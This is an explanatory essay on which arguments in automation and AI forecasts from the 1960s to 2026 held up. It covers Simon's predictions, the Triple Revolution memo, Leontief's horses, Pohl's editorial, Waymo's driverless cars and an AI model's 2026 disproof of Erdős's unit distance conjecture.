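# Which arguments in automation forecasts from the 1960s to the 2010s held up, and which failed

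## Who made these forecasts, and how can an old argument be judged?

Automation means having machines or software do tasks that people did before. In the early 1960s, when computers were new and unemployment was high, Americans argued loudly about what automation would do to work. The argument returned in the late 1970s, in the 1990s, and again in the 2000s and 2010s. Economists wrote many of the forecasts, but engineers, journalists, a government commission and the editor of a science-fiction magazine also wrote some. Most of them gave reasons for their forecasts, so a reader today can check the reasoning as well as the result.

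Forecasters tended to worry about too much leisure in good years and about mass unemployment in slumps, as a writer in The American Interest noted in 2020.

### The people and the dates

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of writers, academics and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that March. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student radical Tom Hayden. The memorandum described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", a 1960s word for automation that joins computers to self-regulating machines. Most of the text was about cybernation, which the signers blamed for the unemployment of the time and expected to break the link between jobs and income. A White House aide answered on April 6 with a polite letter about the war on poverty, which the committee printed at the back of its pamphlet.

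That August Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to look into the matter. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and the sociologist Daniel Bell. In its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission described the belief that machines were about to make paid work obsolete and wrote, "We dissent from this view." The members also rejected complacency, and asked for public jobs and an income floor.

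Bell had already criticised the committee in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, believed that computers would become capable of nearly anything, but that this would not cause mass unemployment. When the economist Robert Heilbroner criticised Simon's book *The Shape of Automation*, Simon replied in the same magazine in May 1966 that economic institutions, not technology, set the level of employment.

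Wassily Leontief, another future Nobel laureate, was less sure. Reviewing the commission's report in The New York Review of Books that December, he imagined a similar commission for horses in 1907. It would have reported long, steady growth in horse employment and recommended more spending if jobs ran short. Trucks and tractors then took over the horses' work. Readers often meet this comparison in a 1983 version, which Autor and Salomons used as the epigraph to *Robocalypse Now*, but Leontief had made it seventeen years earlier.

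After that the argument mostly stopped. Unemployment fell to 3.4 percent during the Vietnam War, and public attention turned to other disputes. Leontief (1979) helped to restart it with *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, which pointed out that the average work week in manufacturing had dropped from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s and had then stopped falling. He argued that Americans had been absorbing the effect of machines by working less, and that if they no longer did so, the effect would appear as involuntary unemployment. Jeremy Rifkin, a social critic, took a similar fear to a mass audience with *The End of Work* in 1995.

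In the 2000s the debate shifted to what computers could and could not do. Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, posted essays from 2003 warning that robots would take over much of the service sector. A year later the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, in which they argued that computers were good at work that people could write down as rules and poor at most other work. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, published *The Rise of the Robots* in 2015. By then Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford had published their widely quoted estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. In *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee went back to Leontief's horses and gave reasons why people might fare better. They wrote that people want to deal with other people, and that machines were not on course to do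 everything better than humans within the next few years, though this second reason holds only while machines remain less capable.

Brain and Ford were not economists, and neither was Frederik Pohl, the editor of *Galaxy Science Fiction*, who wrote an editorial called "Where the Jobs Go" for the April 1966 issue. The Past Presented's *Technology, Work, and The Future II* reprints it in full. Pohl is included with the professors because he saw something that the Nobel laureates on the committee had overlooked. On a radio programme, he and three guests moved in twelve minutes from discussing automatic typesetting to discussing a machine that would print any book to order. Pohl thought that such a machine was already feasible but that "cultural lag" would keep it out of use for years. He also doubted that machines would copy people's jobs. He noted that printed circuits, rather than a faster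 assembling machine, had made the work of the women who assembled radio components unnecessary.

### Four claims that travel together

Pohl's lag separates two claims that forecasters often treat as one. A typical forecast contains up to four:

1. Machines will be able to do some piece of work.
2. Firms will use them for it.
3. The people who do that work now will lose their jobs.
4. The whole economy will have too little work for those who want it.

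Each can be true while the next is false. In telephone exchanges, for example, Leontief estimated in 1979 that a million long-distance calls needed a few dozen switchboard operators, down from several thousand thirty years earlier. The machines worked, and the telephone companies bought them. Whether operators lost their jobs depended on how many more calls people made, and for a long time the number of calls grew greatly. Bell remarked that without the dial system the industry would have needed every woman in the United States. Whether the country ran short of work depended on everything else Americans were buying.

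There can be a long gap between when a technology is able to do something and when people use it (economists call the use *adoption*). The commission's studies suggested that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first small commercial application, and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy.

A machine can come into use without eliminating jobs, because an occupation usually includes several tasks. A task is one piece of work, such as adding up a column of figures, and an occupation is the set of tasks that one person is paid to do. A bookkeeper, for example, also chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. A machine that takes over one task may leave the bookkeeper employed, and may even make the remaining tasks worth more. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, criticized other writers for missing this mechanism. Growth can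 also protect jobs. Bell cited a survey of 1,325,000 federal employees in agencies that had brought in computers. Over three years the machines displaced 1,628 of them, and no more than 2 percent of those, about thirty people, lost their jobs. But government was expanding, so the survey is weak evidence of what computers would do in an industry that was not growing.

*Productivity* is output per hour worked. If it rises by 3 percent and output stays the same, employers need about 3 percent fewer hours of labour. Bell applied this to a labour force of 70 million and found that the economy had to create some two million jobs a year to keep employment level. Whether those jobs appear depends on *aggregate demand*, which is total spending on goods and services. With productivity growing at 3 percent and the labour force at about 1.5 percent, spending has to grow by roughly 4.5 percent a year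 after inflation to keep unemployment from rising, or a little less if people work shorter hours. Economists reserve the phrase *technological unemployment* for the case in which machines replace workers faster than new work appears.

The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" because its members thought that machines determined which people lost their jobs, while total spending largely determined how many stayed out of work. Leontief thought this view too comfortable, and he especially distrusted the productivity figures. He wrote that when a constant harvest is divided by a shrinking number of horses, output per horse soars even as tractors drive the horses off the farm. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't show that workers' jobs are safe.

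### Checking an argument step by step

Bell's 1965 essay is a decent model of how to judge a forecast, because he broke the committee's case into three propositions and judged each separately. He rejected as false the claim that automation was a radical break from earlier mechanisation in its economic effects. He thought the claim that technological change was speeding up was unprovable, and probably false if measured by productivity. He accepted that high unemployment was real and serious, but denied that automation had caused it.

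Any old forecast can be judged the same way, by listing its premises, the steps from those premises to its conclusion, and its date, then checking each separately against what happened. An argument *held up* if its steps proved true and *failed* if one of them proved false. It stays *undecided* if it depends on a condition that has not yet occurred. For example, an argument about machines that can do everything stays undecided while there is still some work machines cannot do. A wrong date should be recorded separately, because someone who reasoned well about a machine but expected it thirty years too soon made a different mistake from someone whose reasoning would have failed at any date.

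Pohl's editorial was partly right. He wrote it during a strike that had shut down New York's subways, and he asked why workers whose jobs had hardly changed should want so much more money. He answered that Smith, whose job no machine has touched, lives next door to Jones, whose output machines have multiplied, and Smith's children wear out as many clothes as Jones's. That premise was sound, and the strike ended with subway pay going from $3.18 to $4.14 an hour. It is also close to what economists now call cost disease, the tendency of work with slow productivity growth to become relatively more expensive. But Pohl also predicted more and worse strikes for as long as the gap between jobs like Smith's and Jones's lasted. Large strikes became much rarer in the United States after the 1970s, although many people in jobs like Smith's still lived near people in jobs like Jones's. Pohl was wrong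 to assume that workers who want equal pay will strike for it, since they can also get a raise by changing employers, and can lose the union that would have called the strike.

A conclusion can also come true when the argument for it was poor. Many forecasters of the 1960s expected American factories to shed workers because machines would do the work. Akst's *Automation Anxiety* reports that the country did lose 6.3 million manufacturing jobs, 36 percent of the total, between January 1990 and January 2010. The forecasters were right about the losses but at best half right about the cause, because imports and outsourcing took many of those jobs. Some economists think they took the majority, according to The American Interest. The cause matters when someone uses the same argument to predict the future of jobs that do not face foreign competition.

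### What people remember

All this assumes that we have the forecast as its author made it, and often we do not. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser went back to the original sources for many predictions about artificial intelligence. He found real hype, which peaked between 1956 and 1973. For instance, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978. But Muehlhauser also found that later writers commonly exaggerate some of the best-known examples of hype.

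In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. People who quote him tend to stop there, but in the same passage he said that the division of labour would follow comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if the other party is better at everything. He therefore expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, even once machines could do that work. The American Interest quoted his prediction without this context and misdated it to 1956.

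*Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, which is a reason to doubt its accuracy.

Sceptics went largely unquoted. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found 27 percent expecting human-level machines within twenty years and 42 percent expecting them to take more than fifty. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer would one day read handwriting faster than a person, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested there that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component did an easily described job. The neural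 networks that eventually did both fit this description fairly well. Muehlhauser judged the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the methods of the day largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

His study was short, by his own account, and it covered forecasts about AI rather than jobs. But forecasts about jobs have been treated the same way. Free Systems' *The Cybernation Revolution* calls the experts of 1964 "SUPER wrong" and misnames their memorandum the "Triple Threat". Akst lists Heilbroner as a member of the committee, but Heilbroner's name is not on the published list of signers.

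The way such examples are selected is a deeper problem. Muehlhauser noticed that about 70 percent of the 65 AI forecasts in the best-known collection came from three groups of people, some with close ties to those who had assembled it. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old fears about technology, lists automation scares by decade from the 1920s onwards. The list cannot show how often such fears come true, because the project looked for ones that seem foolish now. Bell warned in 1965 that computers were about to wipe out an entire craft in the printing trade. They did, and by the 1980s linotype operators had almost vanished from American newspapers, but people don't usually retell that as a story about automation panic.

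Reassuring forecasts that went wrong get even less attention. In November 1965 Bell wrote in The New York Review of Books that full employment was "no problem" for any modern government willing to use its fiscal powers. Ten years later American unemployment reached 9 percent, and inflation had made governments afraid to use those powers.

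## Did machines take over work as soon as forecasters said?

Mostly they did not. Forecasters who put dates on machine abilities tended to predict them too early, often by decades. A smaller group made the opposite mistake and assumed that machines would never do what they could not yet do. Several people in both groups still reasoned well about part of the problem.

### Four predictions for 1967

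In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk to a meeting of operations researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations make decisions. His colleague Allen Newell had helped him write it. Mathematics could already schedule a factory, Simon told them, but executives spend most of their time on problems that have no formula, such as how to word a policy on sick leave. He thought computers were about to handle those too. The blog Conversable Economist reprints his four predictions, all for the following ten years:

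1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

Simon admitted that he had few working examples. A program of his own found proofs in logic, one by two other researchers learned to tell an A from an O, another designed small electric motors, and several could play rudimentary chess. He extrapolated from these and from the speed of research at the time.

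Simon's ten-year forecast for chess took 40 years to come true. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best human player, in a six-game match in 1997. This exactly matched the revised forecast Simon had given in June 1994, when he told Stewart (1994), in the *Omni* magazine interview *Herbert A. Simon*, that he had been off "by a factor of four" and that the job would take 40 years in all. He blamed the original error on having expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which never came.

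The excuse explains only part of the gap, because no amount of enthusiasm in the 1960s could have provided the computing power that later chess machines used. Simon and Newell's program of the 1950s tried to play as people do, by following a few promising lines, and a ten-year-old beat it. By 1994 the best chess computer examined 50 million positions before each move, while a grandmaster considers perhaps a hundred. Simon did not accept that Deep Blue had won by speed alone. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997), he and Seirawan pointed out that after various shortcuts the machine followed up only four or five continuations at each move, and that its makers claimed to have improved its chess knowledge between its two matches with Kasparov.

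*Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997), a post to an internet mailing list, proposed the Robbins problem as the closest match to the theorem Simon and Newell predicted. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether a short list of axioms was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. Software at Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1996 that it was. Sullivan noted that the program did not discover the theorem, since a person had posed the question sixty years earlier. In 2026 there is little doubt that computers can prove important new theorems, but Simon and Newell were about thirty years early even for the proving.

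Simon counted his prediction about music as a success. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had used a computer at the University of Illinois to compose the *Illiac Suite*. Simon played a recording to several professional musicians without telling them what it was, and they found it aesthetically interesting. But in the 1957 talk he had already mentioned a competent judge who thought the Illinois computer's music was interesting, so by that test the prediction had come true before he made it.

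By 1994 Simon remembered the targets as easier than they were. The music of "considerable aesthetic value" had become music "of aesthetic interest", and a machine only had to prove a theorem, not discover it. On those terms, he told Stewart, everything except chess had happened by 1967, though he allowed that one could quibble about whether "most" psychological theories had become programs. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange with Rapaport, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. As published, the chess and theorem predictions missed their date by about three decades, and the other two are too loosely worded to settle.

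### Every function in an organisation

Simon made a much larger claim in 1960, in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Langlois (2002) quotes it at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Within "much less than twenty-five years", Simon wrote, people would have the technical means to replace humans with machines in any function of an organisation. He added that this "says nothing of how we shall use them", so he was forecasting what machines would be able to do, not how widely they would be used. He expected people to keep many jobs anyway, because of comparative advantage.

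Simon's better-known prediction, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years", also dates from 1960. Muehlhauser prints the whole passage and gives that year, but other writers date it to 1956 or 1965, so the deadline they report ranges from 1976 to 1985. The 1965 date probably comes from Simon's book *The Shape of Automation*, which appeared that year. According to the publisher's description of *Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems*, two of the book's three subjects were "Will the Corporation be Managed by Machines?" and "The New Science of Management Decision", both of which Simon had published in 1960. The 1956 date seems to have no basis, unless writers have confused the prediction with Simon's announcement to his students in January 1956 that he had built a machine that could think.

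Simon's claim failed, whichever year we count from. His own remarks in 1983, two years before the later deadline, are good evidence. Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, reported a talk Simon gave to a business club in New York. Simon described a program that diagnosed illnesses well enough for a doctor to consult it on a hard case. But he thought that a machine able to look around a room and count the people in it was still at or beyond the frontier of robotics, and he complained that most computers were used to crunch numbers. A machine that cannot find the people in a room cannot do a receptionist's job, let alone every job. Even in December 2026, when AI models could do a large share of an organisation's thinking work, no machine could do all of its physical work.

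Herbert Simon was more accurate about which abilities machines would match first than about when they would do so. In 1960 he wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem-solving within the next decade, but that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". Most people at the time would have guessed the opposite, since machines already did so much manual work and so little thinking. By 1983 he was saying that a college professor was much easier to automate than a bulldozer operator.

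Langlois argues that people find it easy to take an egg out of a refrigerator because the abilities it requires evolved over a very long time, and find algebra hard because they evolved no such abilities for it. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to automate. Simon's own explanation was that a bulldozer has to work on unprepared ground, while a problem in logic looks the same every time.

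The hands and legs did come last. Robots still struggled to move around an unfamiliar house and do ordinary chores in 2026, long after computers had surpassed people at chess. But neural networks became good at recognising objects in photographs in the 2010s, several years before any program could draft a competent report or debug someone else's software. So specialised problem-solving came first, as Simon expected, although vision came before general problem-solving.

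Anyone who used his ordering to predict which workers would lose their jobs first would also have been wrong for at least several decades. Factories had been replacing manual workers since long before 1960, without machines that could match a human hand. They arranged the work so that a machine handled the same part in the same place every time.

### The left turn

Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made the best-known mistake in the other direction, underestimating what machines would be able to do. In 2004 they expected people to keep most of the work that nobody could write down as rules. Their example was a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who takes in the speed of the other cars, the lights, the pedestrians and perhaps a policeman waving. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would reproduce what the driver does.

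Six years later Google announced that it had been testing driverless cars on Californian roads. The project became the company Waymo, which by November 2026 was giving more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. City taxis regularly have to turn left, so Waymo's cars must be able to do it. Sataua also reported the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

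Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write the rules down, and nobody has. They were wrong to conclude that nobody could build the machine. Engineers instead trained neural networks on recorded examples. The network predicts what an object is, or where a cyclist will be in three seconds, and training adjusts it each time the prediction is off. After enough examples it predicts well, though no engineer could say exactly how.

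Muehlhauser noticed that Hubert Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he plainly meant a digital computer running the programs of 1965. Claude Shannon had avoided this mistake a few years earlier by saying that pattern recognition might need a different type of machine. A claim that a particular method will fail can stay true after someone finds another method that works.

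Two years before Levy and Murnane, Langlois reached a similar conclusion from economics. Simon had written in 1960 that one can cope with an unpredictable environment either by building something that adapts to it or by simplifying the environment. Explorers who crossed the American West on foot adapted to the terrain, and the railway companies later simplified it by laying track. Langlois argued that simplifying is almost always cheaper, so firms would keep building machines that do one narrow thing in tidy surroundings. He expected work like driving on roads meant for humans to be costly to automate, and he thought people would move into jobs such as truck driving. Waymo did need well over a decade and billions of dollars to automate driving, but its owners paid, and its cars now adapt to ordinary streets.

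Waymo's driverless cars do not adapt to everything. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued (Dnistran, *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*). Waymo operates in 13 areas by Aguilar Prieto's count and 15 by Potter's.

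Freeways have no left turns across traffic, and for most of their length they are simpler to drive than city streets, but the cars got into trouble on them when something unusual happened. Levy and Murnane picked the wrong manoeuvre, but they were right to worry about situations that no one has prepared the machine for, which were still difficult in late 2026.

### Why factories waited

In January 1965, Charles Silberman wrote in *Fortune* that ten years after computers came into use, no major American industry had a fully automated process, and he saw no prospect of one in the immediate future. Daniel Bell quoted him that year in an essay for The New York Review of Books.

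Bell also cited a Labor Department study of what computers would do in the country's 36 largest industries over the next decade. The department saw no likelihood of computerisation in 16 of them and expected computers only in the offices of another six. Computers might control production in the other 14, but eight of those, such as oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanised. So the department expected a large change on the shop floor in about six of the 36 industries.

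Bell concluded that an economy of computer-run factories with a handful of workers was science fiction. He was right for the ten years the department was considering, but the study would have been a bad guide to a longer period. The 16 industries it classed as hopeless prospects for computers all use them now, because computers became small and cheap enough to put inside almost any machine.

John Diebold, a consultant whose 1952 book helped popularize the word "automation", held that automating meant thinking about a whole process as one system, not buying machines to do the old tasks one by one. To automate house-building, a firm would redesign the house so that machines could put it together, rather than invent a mechanical bricklayer. Such a redesign means changing the product, the plant layout, the suppliers and everyone's job, usually while the old equipment still works well. The need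 for these changes explains much of the delay, even though Diebold himself claimed that technological change was speeding up, and Bell called his book *Beyond Automation* "a disgrace".

The history of matches fits his account. Langlois describes how cottagers around the Swedish town of Jönköping first made them by hand, dividing up the chopping, dipping and box-gluing among households. From 1870 the inventor Alexander Lagerman built machines that combined many of these steps, often in an order that no hand worker had used.

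Robots seemed to avoid the need for redesign, because a robot arm could stand where a worker had stood. The American inventor George Devol applied for a patent on one in 1954. In 1961, General Motors put the resulting machine, the Unimate, to work in New Jersey, lifting hot metal castings out of a die-casting machine. The job suited a robot because the castings were dangerous to handle and always came out in the same place. Few other jobs were as suitable, and Unimation, the firm that made the robot, did not turn a profit until 1975. That was 21 years after the patent application, close to the roughly 19 years that the national commission's studies suggested a major discovery takes to have a large effect.

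Production engineers were still optimistic that year. The International Institution for Production Engineering Research, known as CIRP, had surveyed experts by the Delphi method, in which organisers send out a questionnaire several times and show everyone the group's answers between rounds. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, reprints a summary. The experts reached good agreement on 94 future events, and 24 of these pointed to a fully computer-run automatic factory well before 2000. They gave these median dates:

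| By | What the experts expected |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Software that automates and optimises every step of making a part, in wide use |
| 1985 | Complete plants under the control of a central computer |
| 1990 | More than half of new machine tools working in linked systems, with automatic handling of parts between them |

None of this happened when forecasters said it would. A few "lights-out" plants run for long stretches without workers, such as the one where the Japanese firm FANUC uses robots to build robots, but they are still unusual.

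Baudin, a manufacturing consultant, thinks the experts misjudged the direction of automation as well as its speed. They imagined one central computer running everything, although the first successful personal computer kit had gone on sale a year earlier and factories were already using small controllers to run machines. He calls the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's answers, group-think. That is a little harsh, but the method does bring experts into agreement without giving them new information about factories.

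Langlois suggests that the last stretch to a workerless factory is so long because a fast production line depends on every part arriving exactly as planned. One wrong part can stop the whole line, and the faster the line, the more output is lost. Firms therefore surround their most automatic equipment with mechanics, inspectors and schedulers, who deal with unexpected problems before they reach it. The CIRP experts overlooked these workers when they forecast the equipment.

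The price of computing also caused delays. Simon, who had made his boldest forecasts more than twenty years earlier, said in 1983 that computing had become cheap enough only in the previous five or ten years to make many of his field's ideas profitable rather than merely interesting.

Workers could also delay a new machine. In the 1960s New York's newspaper publishers wanted to replace linotype machines, which cast lines of type in hot metal, with computers. They offered to cut jobs only as printers left or retired, but the union insisted on keeping the existing number of jobs permanently. The two sides settled in 1974 on lifetime jobs for the printers already there, and *The New York Times* last set pages in hot metal in 1978.

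Frederik Pohl's editorial, reprinted in The Past Presented, describes an automatic train that ran on New York's subway in the early 1960s. The union leader Mike Quill called it the "Headless Horseman". At the union's insistence it carried a standby motorman, whose main work was to walk from one end of the train to the other whenever it reached the end of the line. After a year's trial a fire destroyed the train, to everyone's unspoken relief, according to Pohl, and the authority announced no plan to build another. Pohl thought driverless trains on the main routes could not be far off, but sixty years later New York's subway trains still have drivers.

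Many people in the 1960s believed that these delays were shrinking. The publisher Gerard Piel argued that inventions were reaching industry ever faster, and people who agreed with him cited the transistor. Bell answered that such examples leave out inventions that industry has yet to adopt. In 1946 and 1947, forecasters widely expected cheap atomic energy to transform the power supply, but almost twenty years later it could barely compete with coal.

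### Jobs that nobody needed done

Pohl's doubt that machines would copy people's jobs has held up better than his forecast about trains. He compared people who expect a cheaper rival at their own work to a twelfth-century weapons expert who would use modern technology to make sharper lances. Horse breeders lost their market to the tractors and trucks that cities began sending to farms, not to more efficient horse breeders. He expected typesetters, bank tellers, retail clerks, accounting departments and much of the book trade to be displaced in the same way.

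Pohl was right about typesetters. Reporters and editors began to type into computers that could also set the page, which eliminated the retyping of their copy rather than speeding it up. The designer of the typesetting systems fought over in an earlier newspaper strike had told Pohl that the systems were already obsolete when the strike began.

Books printed to order arrived about thirty years after Pohl and the others on the radio programme proposed a machine to replace presses, binderies, warehouses and travelling salesmen. The American book wholesaler Ingram started a business printing single copies on demand in the late 1990s, and according to The Past Presented in 2017, Pohl's future had arrived. That overstates the change, because publishers still print most paper books in batches, bind them and store them in warehouses. The e-book, which Pohl did not foresee, takes his idea further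 by doing away with printing too.

Bank tellers are Pohl's most interesting example, because for decades he looked wrong. He said that electronic credit systems would replace them completely, and that a black box that took in ten-dollar bills and gave change was unlikely to. Banks installed cash machines anyway. Langlois stated in 2002 that these machines had reduced the number of tellers, but he gave no figures, and by David Autor's count the United States had slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Teller numbers then fell steeply, as customers paid by card, banked by phone and had less reason to visit a branch. Pohl was right about the cause, but he had suggested that the long run might now mean "years or even months", and this took about half a century. Retail clerks and accounting departments, which he named in the same sentence, still exist.

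The driverless taxi is an exception to Pohl's rule because it does a taxi driver's job on the same streets. Engineers in the 1960s could rarely copy a job like that, so they had to change the work until a simple machine could do it, or find a way to do without it. With machine learning, engineers can now copy some work that nobody knew how to simplify. Machines that do such work don't have to wait for Diebold's redesign, which was one of the main causes of the old delays. They still have to satisfy regulators, and California allowed Waymo's cars on its freeways and then withdrew permission.

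## Is it true that inventors cannot be automated?

Many people who accepted that machines would set type or drive trucks made an exception for inventors. In doing so, they mixed up three claims. The first was that a machine cannot come up with anything new. The second was that inventing, building and maintaining machines would employ the people the machines displaced. The third, made by some writers, was that people would still choose which problems to solve even if machines solved them. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a machine could solve problems very well but need a person to choose each one, and inventing could remain entirely human while employing very few people.

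### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She added notes, and in the last one warned readers not to expect too much of the machine, which had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She wrote that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and so help them use what they already knew.

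Lovelace's argument starts from the premise that the machine only follows instructions, which has been true of Babbage's engine and every ordinary program since. She then concluded that the person giving the instructions gets nothing new from the machine. That inference is doubtful, and she seems to have partly noticed this. She expected that rearranging mathematics to suit the engine would shed new light on the subject, and she thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express harmony in its terms.

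In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing answered two objections to the idea that machines can be original. To the objection that machines never do anything really new, he replied that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow from what they had been taught. He said the objection that machines cannot surprise us was false, because they often surprised him, mostly when he had not bothered to calculate what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tended to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, in which case nobody would need to run a program to find out its result.

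Later in the paper, Turing proposed building a learning machine and teaching it much as one teaches a child. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. Neural networks fit this description closely. Lovelace's premise fails for such machines as well, since nobody has ordered them to do the particular things they end up doing.

Turing was arguing about what machines could do in principle, but Simon and Newell, in the 1957 lecture that Conversable Economist reprints, said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw. It worked backwards from the statement to be proved, looking for known theorems from which the statement would follow, and used rules of thumb to skip unpromising routes. Simon stressed that it searched for proofs rather than checking them,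 and he regarded the search as the creative part of a scientist's work. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's logic textbook, *Principia Mathematica*, and one of its proofs was neater than theirs.

A single new proof refutes the claim that a program can't produce anything new. Simon and Newell were right that machines could create, but only in a sense too weak to affect anyone's job. Logicians already knew that all 38 theorems the Logic Theorist proved were true, and the program could not have replaced a logician.

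### Ideation and creative intelligence

By the 2010s the claim had become less philosophical. In their 2014 book *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee listed "ideation", the ability to come up with new ideas, among the skills in which people still beat computers. They had never seen a truly creative machine. Scientists thought of new hypotheses and chefs of new dishes, and computers helped with such work but didn't drive it. Some programs could write clean prose, but none could figure out what to write about next.

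All of this was a fair description of 2014, but as a forecast it rested only on the assumption that things would stay the same for a while. The remark about prose also involves a different ability, because deciding what to write about means choosing the question.

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) named "creative intelligence" as one of three engineering bottlenecks that would keep some occupations safe from computers. They argued that creative work has to be both new and valuable. A program can easily produce new combinations of familiar ideas, but it is hard to tell which ones are valuable. For that, they thought, programmers would have to state human values clearly enough to encode them, and those values vary between cultures and change over time. They concluded that computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the next decades.

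This argument failed in the same way as Levy and Murnane's argument about the left turn. Nobody has written down what makes a joke or a melody good, but neural networks picked up a rough sense of it from human work and from people's ratings of their output. Broady, Dunson and Barr concluded in *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026) that generative AI has overcome the creative bottleneck. One of the studies they cite found that people rated ChatGPT 3.5's jokes at least as funny as human jokes. Frey and Osborne had used subtle jokes as their example of something hard to automate, so this is close to their own test, although a joke need not be very subtle to please strangers in a survey. Writing jokes also has little to do with inventing, and the 2026 results in mathematics, cryptography and medicine are much better evidence on whether inventors can be automated.

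### What machines invented in 2026

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully scaled grid does a little better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014.

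*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how the construction works and why people had missed it. Erdős's grid amounts to a set of numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The obvious way to improve on it is to choose a richer number system and take ever more points from it. Sawin pointed out that this gives the same answer as Erdős's grid in every system, so a mathematician who tried it would see no sign of being close. The model instead kept the size of the points bounded and moved through an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine contributors, had once looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow in this way, but he found the idea "very scary" and made no progress.

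People chose the problem, since OpenAI's staff were testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model then produced the whole proof in one go. People improved the write-up, and the nine mathematicians checked the argument and shortened it. Sawin, for instance, saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used many.

The nine disagreed somewhat about how much credit the model deserved for originality. Arul Shankar wrote that such models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in a similar time if anyone had had a reason to assemble one. She also complained that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gives some support to the view that the idea was within reach. A research system built on a different company's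 model, with no internet access, reached the same central design after 15 rounds of exploration. But the system's builders picked the problem after it had been solved, which is easier than picking it beforehand.

Timothy Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians' work would soon be over, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved the conjecture. He reasoned that a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof would have needed a major new idea. But he doubted that this distinction would still be reassuring in two years.

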